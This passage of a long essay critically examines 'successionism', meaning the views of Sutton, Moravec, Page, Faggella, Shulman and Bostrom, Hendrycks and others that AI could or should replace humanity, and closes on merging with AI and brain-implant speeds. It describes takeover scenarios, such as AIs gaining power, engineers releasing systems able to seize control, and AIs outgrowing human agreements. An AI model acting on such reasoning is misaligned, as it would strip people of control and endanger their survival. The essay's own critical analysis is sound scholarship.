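Humanity has no unified government, but it has sometimes limited a technology without one. Most states have signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Sutton could reply that these are easy cases, because germ weapons are hard to aim and cloning people isn't lucrative, while AI offers enormous profits and military power. The Soviet Union also signed the treaty and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. These points make a lasting worldwide ban look difficult but not impossible, particularly while the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories.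 They also give no reason to think that a delay of ten or twenty years is out of reach.

The claim that researchers will eventually work out intelligence is hard to dispute, since brains are physical and evolution produced them without understanding anything. The argument doesn't strictly need this claim, because engineers may build a superintelligence before they understand it. There is also little reason to expect progress to halt at the human level. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned without human games, beat AlphaGo. A decision to stop could halt progress, so the third premise depends on the first.

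Intelligence leads to power less reliably than Sutton suggests. Physicists built the atom bomb, for example, but politicians decided what to do with it. A very capable system with no money, legal rights or access to machinery might stay weak for a long time. But it could also earn all three or persuade people to grant them, and systems that did so would become more powerful than those that didn't. People who worry about AI takeover reason the same way, though they fear the outcome that Sutton welcomes.

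At the event that the Schwartz Reisman Institute described, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is too generous to humans. The first people to settle New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries, though they had no hostility toward it and presumably wanted to keep it as a source of food.

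Sutton calls the four premises "clear and sure to happen". Even if someone gave each of them a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all four would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

An outcome with a two-in-three probability is a serious possibility but far from inevitable. The conclusion is also broader than it sounds. Buterin's merger of people and machines would count as succession, because augmented humans would satisfy the conclusion, and so might a world where AI holds most of the power and ordinary people live on comfortably.

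A defender of Sutton could argue that if succession were inevitable, fighting it would be wasted effort, and people might as well find something in it to admire. That would be sensible, but it would not give anyone a reason to hasten succession. Sutton also grants that succession could turn out well or badly, and as long as people can influence the outcome, they have a reason to take their time.

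### From replication to design

Sutton gave Patel several reasons to welcome succession even if it isn't inevitable. One is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building an intelligence would mean they had finally done so. That would be a triumph for science, but it wouldn't require succession.

He puts more weight on the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without knowing how they work, so parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence. Humans are now starting the fourth stage, in which minds design intelligent things that they understand and can therefore change quickly and in new ways. Designed minds will design others, and copying may stop altogether.

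Sutton's own research makes this contrast less clear. His best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), argues that programs that learn from experience and use huge amounts of computation keep outperforming programs built around human knowledge. Engineers who take this approach understand the learning method but not necessarily what the system has learned, much as parents don't fully understand what their child has learned. A superintelligence produced this way would mark a change in speed and material, but perhaps not yet the move to understanding that Sutton admires.

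A new stage of the universe isn't better than the last merely because it comes later, even if the transition is clean. The universe has no point of view apart from those of the beings in it, so Sutton would need to say what makes designed intelligence valuable. Faggella tries to answer that question with his standard for a worthy successor.

### Children who replace everyone

Sutton also suggests that people could regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as strangers and feel horrified. He thinks people can choose between these reactions, though he finds it odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice. Patel replies that kinship gives people little reason to welcome their successors. He points out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who learned the next generation would be Nazis would worry about giving them power.

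The comparison with children has another weakness. Human children take over because their parents grow old and die regardless, and one family's children don't usually displace every other family. A few companies are developing the AIs Sutton has in mind, and most people whom those AIs might replace had no part in it. Sutton could correctly reply that every generation eventually replaces the whole of the one before, and often horrifies it, but the old normally get to live out their lives first, and their grandchildren are among the replacements. Calling AIs our children doesn't guarantee either of these things for the people they replace.

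Sutton asked Patel whether he was thinking of Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, soon after modern humans spread through Europe, and about 2 per cent of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from them. It is not obvious that this precedent should reassure a species facing replacement.

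### Servants, citizens and successors

Sutton objects to controlling powerful AI systems because he thinks it would be wrong to keep them as slaves, but he doesn't apply this objection to every machine. At the Schwartz Reisman Institute event, he said that self-driving cars, for example, needn't have unrestricted freedom. For some more capable systems, he thinks "citizen" may be a better model than "tool". He sees no need for an AI's goals to match ours exactly, since people with different goals manage to live together, and he considers it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. He also warned that AIs that people keep in an inferior position might one day assert themselves as successors.

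This argument is serious if such systems have interests of their own, because owning them could then be a great wrong. But freeing them wouldn't require giving them everything, just as abolishing slavery didn't require the former owners to hand over the future and disappear. Citizenship, if it worked, would mean sharing power, which sounds more like an alternative to succession than a path to it.

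Equal rights might not work for long. Human citizens can have one vote each because they can't copy themselves. In his interview with Patel, Sutton discussed an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn new things and then absorbs what they found. If each copy had equal rights, the copies would soon be a majority. A constitution could count them as one citizen, but somebody would have to write that rule and be strong enough to enforce it.

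In the same discussion, Sutton worried that outside information might carry hidden goals that could take over an AI's mind, so the AI would have to guard itself. He treats this as ordinary prudence. Yet when humans want to protect what they value from powerful newcomers, he warns them against the "feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first. It is hard to see why an AI may reasonably protect its goals from corruption but humanity may not.

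### Good values and voluntary change

Patel pressed Sutton on what kind of change he was accepting, arguing that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what would come next before supporting a revolution. Sutton answered that how people feel about change depends largely on how they judge the present. He thinks the present is "pretty bad" and that humanity's record is poor, though perhaps the best there has been. He also pointed out that most people already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments.

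Both observations are fair, but neither removes the worry. A bad situation can get worse, as it did for many Russians. And a superintelligence with its own robots wouldn't need people's cooperation, which even cruel governments have needed.

Patel then proposed treating AI as sensible parents treat their children. They try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm, without planning their whole careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton accepted much of this, agreeing that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, that they teach children general principles, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

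That last condition is hard to meet. His first premise is that succession will happen because nobody can speak or decide for humanity. But then nobody can consent for humanity either, and people who would refuse the change will get it along with those who want it. A person can volunteer for a brain implant, but it is much less clear how eight billion people could volunteer to stop being the ones who shape the future, unless they had some way of saying no.

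### Decentralised cooperation

In the abstract for *The future of AI*, Sutton says that the politics of AI is like the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation. He told Patel that it is rather aggressive to insist that the future of the universe go the way one wants, because other people will want something else and this will lead to conflict. He would rather people worked on goals within their reach, such as their own lives and families.

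This argument has considerable merit. Fear has often served as an excuse for seizing power, and Buterin, who wants humans to keep control, also distrusts a single world authority. But building a superintelligence also imposes one group's vision on everyone else, including families who are busy with their own local goals. A company that builds one is acting no less aggressively than governments that ask it by treaty to wait. Cooperation among people also depends on their being roughly equal in strength and needing one another. If the most intelligent things gain the power, as Sutton expects, succession would remove that balance.

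Sutton argues that succession is inevitable partly because humanity has no means of acting together, and he advises people not to build any. Following this advice would help make his first premise true. The speakers at the Schwartz Reisman Institute event, including Sutton, broadly agreed that technology only appears to follow a fixed upward path, and that culture and individual decisions can change its course. That leaves room for people to decide how fast AI should develop and on what terms, which they could hardly do if succession were as natural and unstoppable as the formation of stars.

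## The case that a worthy AI should replace humanity

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called AIs our children decades before Sutton did. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he describes how genes built brains that could learn and teach, and how knowledge then spread and improved much faster than genes could. He expected machines to carry this knowledge on without us. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that our genes, after four billion years of competition, "have finally outsmarted themselves". Moravec thought people would enjoy the machines' work for a while and then, like "aged parents, silently fade away".

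Moravec proposed an alternative for people who didn't want to fade away. In his best-known thought experiment, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If they notice no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the whole mind is running on a computer. Moravec believed the patient would survive this, because he thought a person is a pattern and not the matter that carries it.

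Moravec wrote affectionately about a future in which AI replaces humanity, but people can be proud of their descendants and still want to stay alive alongside them. Later successionists have tried to give a reason for replacement by arguing that an AI's existence could be worth more than a human's.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly made this argument to Elon Musk at a party. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he was there, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution and said that setting digital minds free would almost certainly turn out well. In Tegmark's account, Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that such minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page called him "speciesist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

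Musk has also told the story many times, so at least two people who were present agree on the main point. The details are less reliable. Vox dates the exchange to 2015, as the New York Times did in 2023, but Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013. Writers usually quote Page as calling digital life "natural and desirable", but those words come from Tegmark's summary, not a recording. Page doesn't appear to have given his own account in public, and a remark in a late-night argument may not be his settled view.

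The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s as a name for discounting an animal's suffering because the animal isn't human. If Page's use of the word is fair, pain in a conscious machine matters as much as similar pain in a person. That is a reason to treat such machines well if they exist, but Page needed a further argument to conclude that they should succeed humanity. Singer himself wants people to stop mistreating animals and has never suggested that animals should replace people.

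### Faggella's standard

Daniel Faggella has done more than anyone else to define which machines would deserve to take over. In his essay "A Worthy Successor", he says that an intelligence to which people would gladly hand the future must be "morally valuable" as well as capable. He thinks creating such a being should be the moral aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.

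Faggella requires two traits in a worthy AI: consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis. Biologists coined the second term for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. He uses it more loosely, for a mind's ability to keep developing and to find new kinds of experience and value. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it, and he sees no reason to insist on this torch if another could carry the flame further.

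In Faggella's view, an AI that felt nothing or could never develop new wants would be unworthy, however powerful it was. A paperclip maker that never wants anything but paperclips would fail even if it had feelings. A system that ran the galaxy efficiently but had no inner life would end what he values. This separates him from Verdon, who in 2026 measured progress by the energy a civilisation captures. Faggella doesn't think a machine earns its place just by winning the competition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but points out that his position still allows digital beings to replace humanity.

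But the two traits don't rule out enough, because a conscious AI that kept discovering new kinds of misery would have both. Faggella would surely call it unworthy, so he needs a third condition, that the experiences be good. He also believes that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, which makes it hard for people to check whether a successor is finding any. Someone who had never heard music could watch other people enjoying it, but people might have to take the word of a mind far beyond ours about what it enjoyed. An AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to say its experiences were good, whether or not they were.

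Faggella is more cautious on policy than his reputation suggests. He told WIRED that his project is "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", and he considers the race between companies reckless. In a 2024 conversation with London Futurists, he discussed a coming "political singularity", when the public realises that the most important political question is whether to build a godlike AI, and under what conditions. His interview series, The Trajectory, has a run of episodes on governing AGI, with guests including Connor Leahy on "slamming the brakes" on the arms race and Andrea Miotti on a "human-first" future. Faggella is the successionists' best-known organiser, but he isn't an accelerationist, because he doesn't want AI to arrive sooner.

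### San Francisco and New York

In June 2025, about 100 people attended Faggella's first widely reported meeting, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He told WIRED he had organised it because the big AI companies no longer talk about the possibility that AGI will end humanity, now that they are competing to build it. The writer Ginevra Davis, who spoke first, argued that programming human preferences into AI could be short-sighted. She proposed "cosmic alignment", or building AI that looks for deeper values than people have found so far. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that if value lies in consciousness, building AI without understanding consciousness is dangerous, because people might enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't. Faggella then argued for his two traits.

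The second meeting took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who reported on it for Vox, could name only the keynote speakers. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave for entering "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In his own talk, Faggella said it would be silly to tie all our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

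Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests disagreed about what should come next. Some hoped to improve the human species, while others wanted descendants who were no longer human. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. This is a very weak sense of survival, since a forger also learns from other people's writing and nobody thinks those people live on in the forged cheques.

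Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view because staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the meeting. People can attend without agreeing with the organiser, as Carson did, but other reporters have also come across the idea. In an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun lists building a worthy successor among the motives she has found in San Francisco's AI industry, along with hope for humanity and a belief that technology can't be stopped.

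### The argument from experience

Most of the moral case for succession rests on a simple idea. Things matter only because they make a difference to some conscious being, so a future is as good as the experiences in it. AIs could have more experiences than humans, and better ones. A future full of AIs could therefore be better than a future full of humans, even if no humans were left. The total value of a future, on this view, is:

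V = N × T × q

N is the number of minds, T is how long each of them lives, and q is how good an average year is for them. AI could raise all three. The average person uses about 2,400 watts for everything from heating to transport. If a digital mind with an equally good life needed 24 watts, the energy that supports 8 billion people would support 800 billion minds. V would then be a hundred times larger, even if nobody were happier than people are now.

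In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom list many ways a digital mind could get more out of each unit of resources than a human could. It might need fewer resources to run, think faster, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. They argue that with so many routes, at least one will probably work. Their argument updates a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much pleasure from everything it consumes that a utilitarian would have to give it all the world's resources. Nozick meant the example to ridicule utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might really build such a being.

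They also warn non-utilitarians against feeling safe. Most people think the state should give more help to those who would benefit more from it. If digital minds would benefit enormously, they could have a better claim than humans to public money or land without anyone's rights being violated. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* raises a similar possibility. Most people think a human life matters more than a frog's. If the reason is that humans have much more of some quality, such as the capacity for joy, then a being with much more of it than humans might matter more than a human does.

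This is a better argument than Moravec's pride or Sutton's stages of the universe, because it gives a reason to think the successors' existence would be good. Many people also accept its starting point in other contexts. They would be sorry to learn that the universe beyond Earth will always be empty, and glad to learn that it contains happy creatures, whatever they look like.

In an essay, the biologist Michael Levin asks, if intelligent, creative agents took his place and humanity's, "what better outcome could I hope for?" *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought*, Extinction Bounties' hostile collection of such statements, quotes the essay at length and objects that Levin doesn't mention paperclip maximisers. He could fairly reply that he was talking only about successors who deserve the future, but then his argument doesn't show that the next powerful system is likely to be one.

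### Whether the successor would feel anything

Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. Current language models learn from human writing about pain and pleasure, so they would probably describe feelings whether or not they had any. Looking inside the system helps only if one already knows which processes produce experience, and researchers disagree about that even for animals. Some theories hold that the right computations are enough, while others hold that consciousness needs a living body. If those other theories are right, a digital successor would have a q of zero no matter how many copies it made.

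A successionist can answer that uncertainty about AI consciousness also gives a reason to replace humanity. If there is an even chance that AIs are conscious, and their future would be a million times better than ours, then replacing humanity now looks far better on average than never doing so. But people could also wait. If the good future would last a billion years, taking a thousand years to find out whether the AIs are conscious would lose a millionth of it, whereas handing over today would lose half of it on average.

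Bostrom reached a similar result in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the source of his figure for lives lost with every second of delay. He calculated that lowering the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. So someone who cares only about the total amount of good experience should be extraordinarily patient. The main reason to hurry is that somebody less careful might build an unworthy successor first. That risk is a reason to make everyone wait, which fits Faggella's interest in governance much better than a race.

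The successor would also need to keep its good qualities after taking power. Someone who wants a universe full of happy minds has to build an AI that will create them, which is as hard an alignment problem as building an AI that looks after people. A misaligned system has no more reason to care about AI welfare than about human welfare. It could create huge numbers of conscious workers and make them miserable if misery made them work faster.

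### Value to whom

Samuel objects in Vox that value is always value to someone and doesn't come from "some cosmic vantage point." "And we're valuable to us," she writes. A successionist can agree that all value is value to someone, since a blissful AI's life would be valuable to that AI. But her objection raises the question of who would be better off if AIs replaced humanity. Humans wouldn't be, and the AIs wouldn't be worse off if nobody built them, since they would never exist.

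The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On his view, the 800 billion digital minds give nobody a reason to create them, however large V would be. Many parents likewise believe they owe a great deal to a child they have and nothing to the children they decided against.

Narveson's view has awkward consequences, though. If possible people don't count, it is hard to explain why it is wrong to create someone who will only suffer, since that person doesn't exist yet either. The view also implies that nothing would be lost if everyone alive happily agreed to have no more children. People who find that terrible already give some weight to lives that haven't begun, and must then explain why those lives should be human.

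In the comments on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an online critique of the idea, one reader argued that anyone who says what makes things valuable has to accept that replacement might be best. That is true if the answer is something general, such as happiness or knowledge, because something else could always have more of it. But people also value particular things. A woman who loves her husband doesn't have to leave him when she meets someone funnier and kinder, and she isn't undervaluing humour and kindness if she stays. Humanity's attachment to itself could be similar. It would give humans a reason to go on existing, though it wouldn't give an outsider who didn't share it much of a reason to help.

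### People who are already alive

Even if a world of AIs would be better, nobody would be entitled to kill eight billion people to bring it about. A hospital may not let a healthy patient die so that the money can pay for two happier ones, and most people would say so without calculating the benefits. A strict utilitarian can agree in practice that killing everyone would be wrong, because it would cause terror and grief. But that suffering would last a few years at most, while the gain would last billions of years, so the suffering is negligible in the utilitarian calculation. Someone who thinks the killing would still be wrong must therefore believe in something the calculation leaves out, such as a right not to be killed.

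AIs could replace humanity without killing anyone if people gradually stopped having children and left the world to them. This is close to what Moravec describes, and it avoids most objections based on rights. But it would take centuries, which removes most of the urgency, and everyone would have to choose not to have children. Some people would go on having them, as people have done through famines and wars, and AIs that respected their rights would have to share the world with them.

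Shulman and Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that sharing would cost almost nothing. They discuss a division in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. If AIs turn each unit of resources into e times as much wellbeing as humans do, and humans keep a share h, then the total as a fraction of the maximum is:

1 − h(1 − 1/e)

If humans keep 0.01 per cent of all resources (h = 0.0001), wiping them out would increase the total value by at most about one part in ten thousand, however efficient the AIs are. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so the same share of that galaxy alone would give humans at least 10 million. If value lies in the quantity of good experience, most of it is far from Earth, and AIs would hardly need to replace humanity to get it.

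A successionist might reply that keeping humans in charge could prevent the good future altogether, because humans might ban digital minds or mistreat them. This is possible, but it is an objection to human control rather than to human survival. The harder problem is that once AIs had nearly everything, humans could not make them honour the agreement, so it would last only as long as the AIs wanted it to. Chakrabarti (2025) tries to prepare for that situation in *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to future AIs based on an earlier one by Häggström and others. The letter gives reasons to preserve humanity that don't assume humans are special. Whether it would persuade an AI depends on what the AI already cares about.

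Some guests on Faggella's series would rather humanity not be replaced at all. The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* is an interview with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk. As the title indicates, his preferred successor is a civilisation that has become wiser with AI's help. This would give Faggella much of what he wants, including growth into forms of value that nobody has yet imagined, without requiring anyone now alive to disappear.

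### Hendrycks on utilitarians in AI companies

Dan Hendrycks thinks the argument from experience has a dangerous number of supporters in AI companies. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he distinguishes two kinds of successionist. Accelerationists want to maximise intelligence and energy use, while total utilitarians want to maximise pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. He considers the utilitarians more dangerous, because their views sound kind and they can promote them openly.

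Hendrycks worries about what utilitarians would do if they had to choose between protecting humans and creating happy AIs. Few utilitarians call for human extinction, and he doesn't claim that they do. But suppose the public votes to limit AI's power, and some engineers believe this would deprive trillions of future AIs of a blissful existence. They might release a system capable of taking control, accepting some risk of human extinction. He sees the 99.99 per cent division as a sign of where utilitarians' loyalties lie. He also notes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. A future in which humans vanish and happy AIs inherit the universe would be a disaster only in the second sense.

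Hendrycks's evidence that such views are common is weaker than his account of where they lead. His only figures come from Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because AI will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's impressions, and Hendrycks gives no survey to back them up. They could still be right, and even a tenth of that number would be alarming in a small team with access to a powerful system.

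Hendrycks also describes personal ties between effective altruists and Anthropic. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who founded major effective altruist organisations and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's models, was once married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement. Nobody disputes that effective altruists are well connected at Anthropic, but these ties are very weak evidence that any of them would risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none would endorse it.

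Michael Druggan left xAI after posting views on AI that Hendrycks calls accelerationist, and Hendrycks suggests that others with similar views have learned to keep quiet. They may have, but the silence doesn't show that such employees exist, because companies without any would be just as quiet.

Hendrycks's argument is stronger when he quotes people who want AI to take over decisions from humans. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. Forethought, a research group where Adelstein has worked, published an essay arguing that people should aim for "a kind of handoff" and worry mainly about getting the wrong kind. One can favour giving up control while opposing human extinction. But people who have handed over control can't insist on surviving if the AI later concludes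 that they shouldn't.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks considers the hope that moral truths exist and that a sufficiently intelligent AI will discover and follow them. He argues that even then humans wouldn't be safe, because nobody knows what those truths are. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, an AI that followed it might see humans as a poor use of resources. People who trust a superior moral reasoner either assume its conclusions will be good for them or don't think that matters.

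Effective altruists who replied to the article said it misdescribed them. Their movement is known for its preoccupation with preventing extinction, and a utilitarian has plenty of reasons to want humans to survive and stay in charge. AIs may feel nothing, suffer, or build a future that isn't worth much. These are good replies, but they all depend on facts that could change. If researchers proved that a certain AI was conscious, happy and reliable, those reasons would no longer apply, and a total utilitarian would only have to weigh the small loss from keeping humans against the small gain from replacing them.

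Another reply was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, and that slave owners would have disliked them too. The comparison shows that a repugnant conclusion can be true, particularly when the people judging it stand to lose from it. But abolition freed people who already existed and were suffering, while the AIs in Hendrycks's example don't exist yet. Even if a conscious AI's pain counts as much as a human's, impartiality between existing beings doesn't oblige anyone to fill the galaxy with new AIs.

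Hendrycks's own alternative is a theory called eigenism. *Eigenism* (2026) agrees that utilitarian logic would tell us to "repeal and replace ourselves", and avoids the conclusion by weighting each being's wellbeing by how closely it is connected to the person making the judgement. In a simplified form, person i values an outcome at:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the wellbeing of individual j, and cᵢⱼ is the strength of individual i's connection to j. A utilitarian sets every c to 1, but an eigenist gives a high c to a daughter and a low one to a stranger. For the eigenist, a trillion happy AIs with no ties to anybody therefore add almost nothing.

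This matches how most people live, but it has drawbacks. A person with few connections would count for little in nearly everyone's sum, however badly they were suffering. One critic noted that a table in the paper appears to give a family dog about three quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures put together. Hendrycks suggests giving the theory to machines, but an AI that cared most about those closest to it might care most about copies of itself. The paper proposes restricting AIs' autonomy until they have become part of human society, which would help only if an AI continued to feel closer to people than to its own copies.

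His political proposal is more troubling. He wants the government to stop utilitarians from having influence in AI companies once machines can do most of the research. A government can reasonably forbid employees to release a dangerous system, whatever their motives. But removing people for leaning towards a moral theory would punish many who have spent their careers trying to prevent extinction, and it would let whoever was in office decide which philosophies are acceptable.

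### A humanism that allows change

Samuel doesn't think people can answer the successionists by declaring that humans must stay as they are. She cites the usual response, Pope Leo's call in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to "remain profoundly human". On this view, technology may cure disease but shouldn't enhance the species. She objects in Vox that humans have never been a fixed category. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and software is changing what we pay attention to. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse.

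The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Samuel interviewed, calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". She objects to the standard by which people rank humans against machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that calling machines "superhuman" leaves out what is most important about being human. When companies define intelligence as doing economically valuable work, a machine that does more of that work looks like a better version of a person. But people don't love their friends for their output, and nobody considers calculators a higher form of life, though they have been better than people at arithmetic for decades.

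Vallor's criticism works well against Verdon, who values intelligence and energy, and against Sutton's view that the future belongs to the most intelligent. It is weaker against Faggella, because he requires consciousness and would reject a machine that only worked hard. To answer him, she also needs the claim that human life has a value that doesn't depend on coming first in any ranking. In *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she also treats the appeal of anti-humanism as a symptom of loneliness and failing institutions, but that explanation, even if correct, doesn't show that anti-humanism is wrong.

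One difficulty for the new humanism is that if people may change themselves a little in each generation, their descendants in a million years could be as strange to us as any AI. The slow route is still better because no one has to lose their place along the way. Each generation would decide how much to change, and its children would know the people they were replacing. A successor that arrived within a few years and took over from everyone at once would offer neither. Samuel's position is mainly about who decides and how fast, and Faggella could accept much of it if he is serious about slowing down.

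### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested what ordinary people think is bad about extinction, using samples totalling 2,507 people from Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

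Most participants disagreed with him. They wanted to prevent extinction, but only about 23 per cent judged the step from 80 per cent of people dying to everyone dying to be the greater loss. The share was a little under half when the question was about zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. It was about half when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and about 77 per cent when they told participants that the survivors would build a future better than today's in every way.

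The results suggest that people usually think first of the deaths, and of the lost future only when something draws their attention to it. This is slightly encouraging for successionists, since an extinction without deaths would avoid what troubles people most. But participants were not asked about successors. Those who valued a wonderful future were presumably picturing humans in it, and might have answered quite differently about a wonderful future for machines.

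People also don't put preventing extinction above everything else. Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) studied attitudes to the risk in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of human extinction in the next century at 5 per cent, but thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority. Arguments did little to change their minds. So most people neither welcome extinction nor think about it as longtermists do.

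Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues came closer to the question of AI successors when they surveyed American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Faggella's worthy successor would be both sentient and smarter than humans. Yet 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. A person can consistently want both the ban and the rights, just as a couple can decide not to have a child and still know that they would owe it a great deal if it were born.

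## Whether humans would merge with AI or be kept by it

Many people who want AI soon don't accept that humans should make way for it. They expect humans to still be around, either because people will merge with AI or because AI will have some reason to look after them. Both are predictions about what will happen, so people who hold them can favour speed and still care a great deal about human survival.

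### Three people who want to change what humans are

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to put electrodes in people's brains. Its first patients are paralysed and use the implant to control computers, but Musk has a larger aim. In 2020 he gave the company's mission as "If you can't beat em, join em". In August 2024 he told Lex Fridman that a person's output averages less than one bit a second over a whole day, while computers can exchange trillions. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) For a fast AI, he said, conversing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He thinks a faster link between brains and computers would make it easier for AI to follow what people collectively want.

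Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had a looser idea of merging in "The Merge", a blog post from December 2017. He thought it had already begun, because phones control what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. It could continue through electrodes, or through close friendship with a chatbot. Altman argued that two species trying to dominate the same planet will fight, so everyone should want to be on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, some of it from OpenAI. The company wants to connect with neurons through ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes.

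If using a phone counts as merging, though, merging offers little protection. Someone who follows a phone's instructions has already given up some control, and connecting more closely to the phone wouldn't restore it.

The technology investor Peter Thiel wants something different. In June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel said that the question had many others implicit in it, and then answered yes. He said he wants a far more radical transformation than a change of sex, one that would alter people's hearts and minds as well as their bodies. But he doesn't want to be uploaded, saying "I'd rather have my body." The philosopher Émile Torres quotes the exchange in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025).

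Thiel's famous pause when asked "Should the human race survive?" is weak evidence that he is indifferent to extinction. The question combines several questions, and someone who hopes for immortal bodies unlike ours could sincerely answer yes to one and no to another. His answer about uploading is more informative. He wants a radically altered human who is still an animal, which neither a brain implant nor a computer copy would give him. Altman has fewer reservations about copies. Torres reports that Altman signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain preserved at death for later uploading.

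### How fast a brain can talk to a machine

Published results fall far short of trillions of bits. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, slightly slower than the company's engineers with a mouse. Implants that decode attempted speech do better. Sean Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, turned a paralysed woman's brain signals into text at 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong, while ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reported a higher rate in 2025, recovering more than 200 bits per second from the brains of sheep as it played sounds to them.

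*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) found that speakers of 17 languages all convey roughly 39 bits per second. The sheep implant was therefore about five times as fast as talking. One of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips can send 7.2 trillion bits per second to neighbouring chips, about 185 billion times the rate of human speech. That comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because most of those bits are intermediate numbers in a calculation, not messages. But an AI that writes 75 words a second, which is not unusual, is still 28 times as fast as someone talking.

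All of these implants read from the brain. Devices that send information in are much cruder. The most successful, the cochlear implant, gives deaf people useful hearing through about 20 electrodes, while a healthy ear has thousands of sensory cells.

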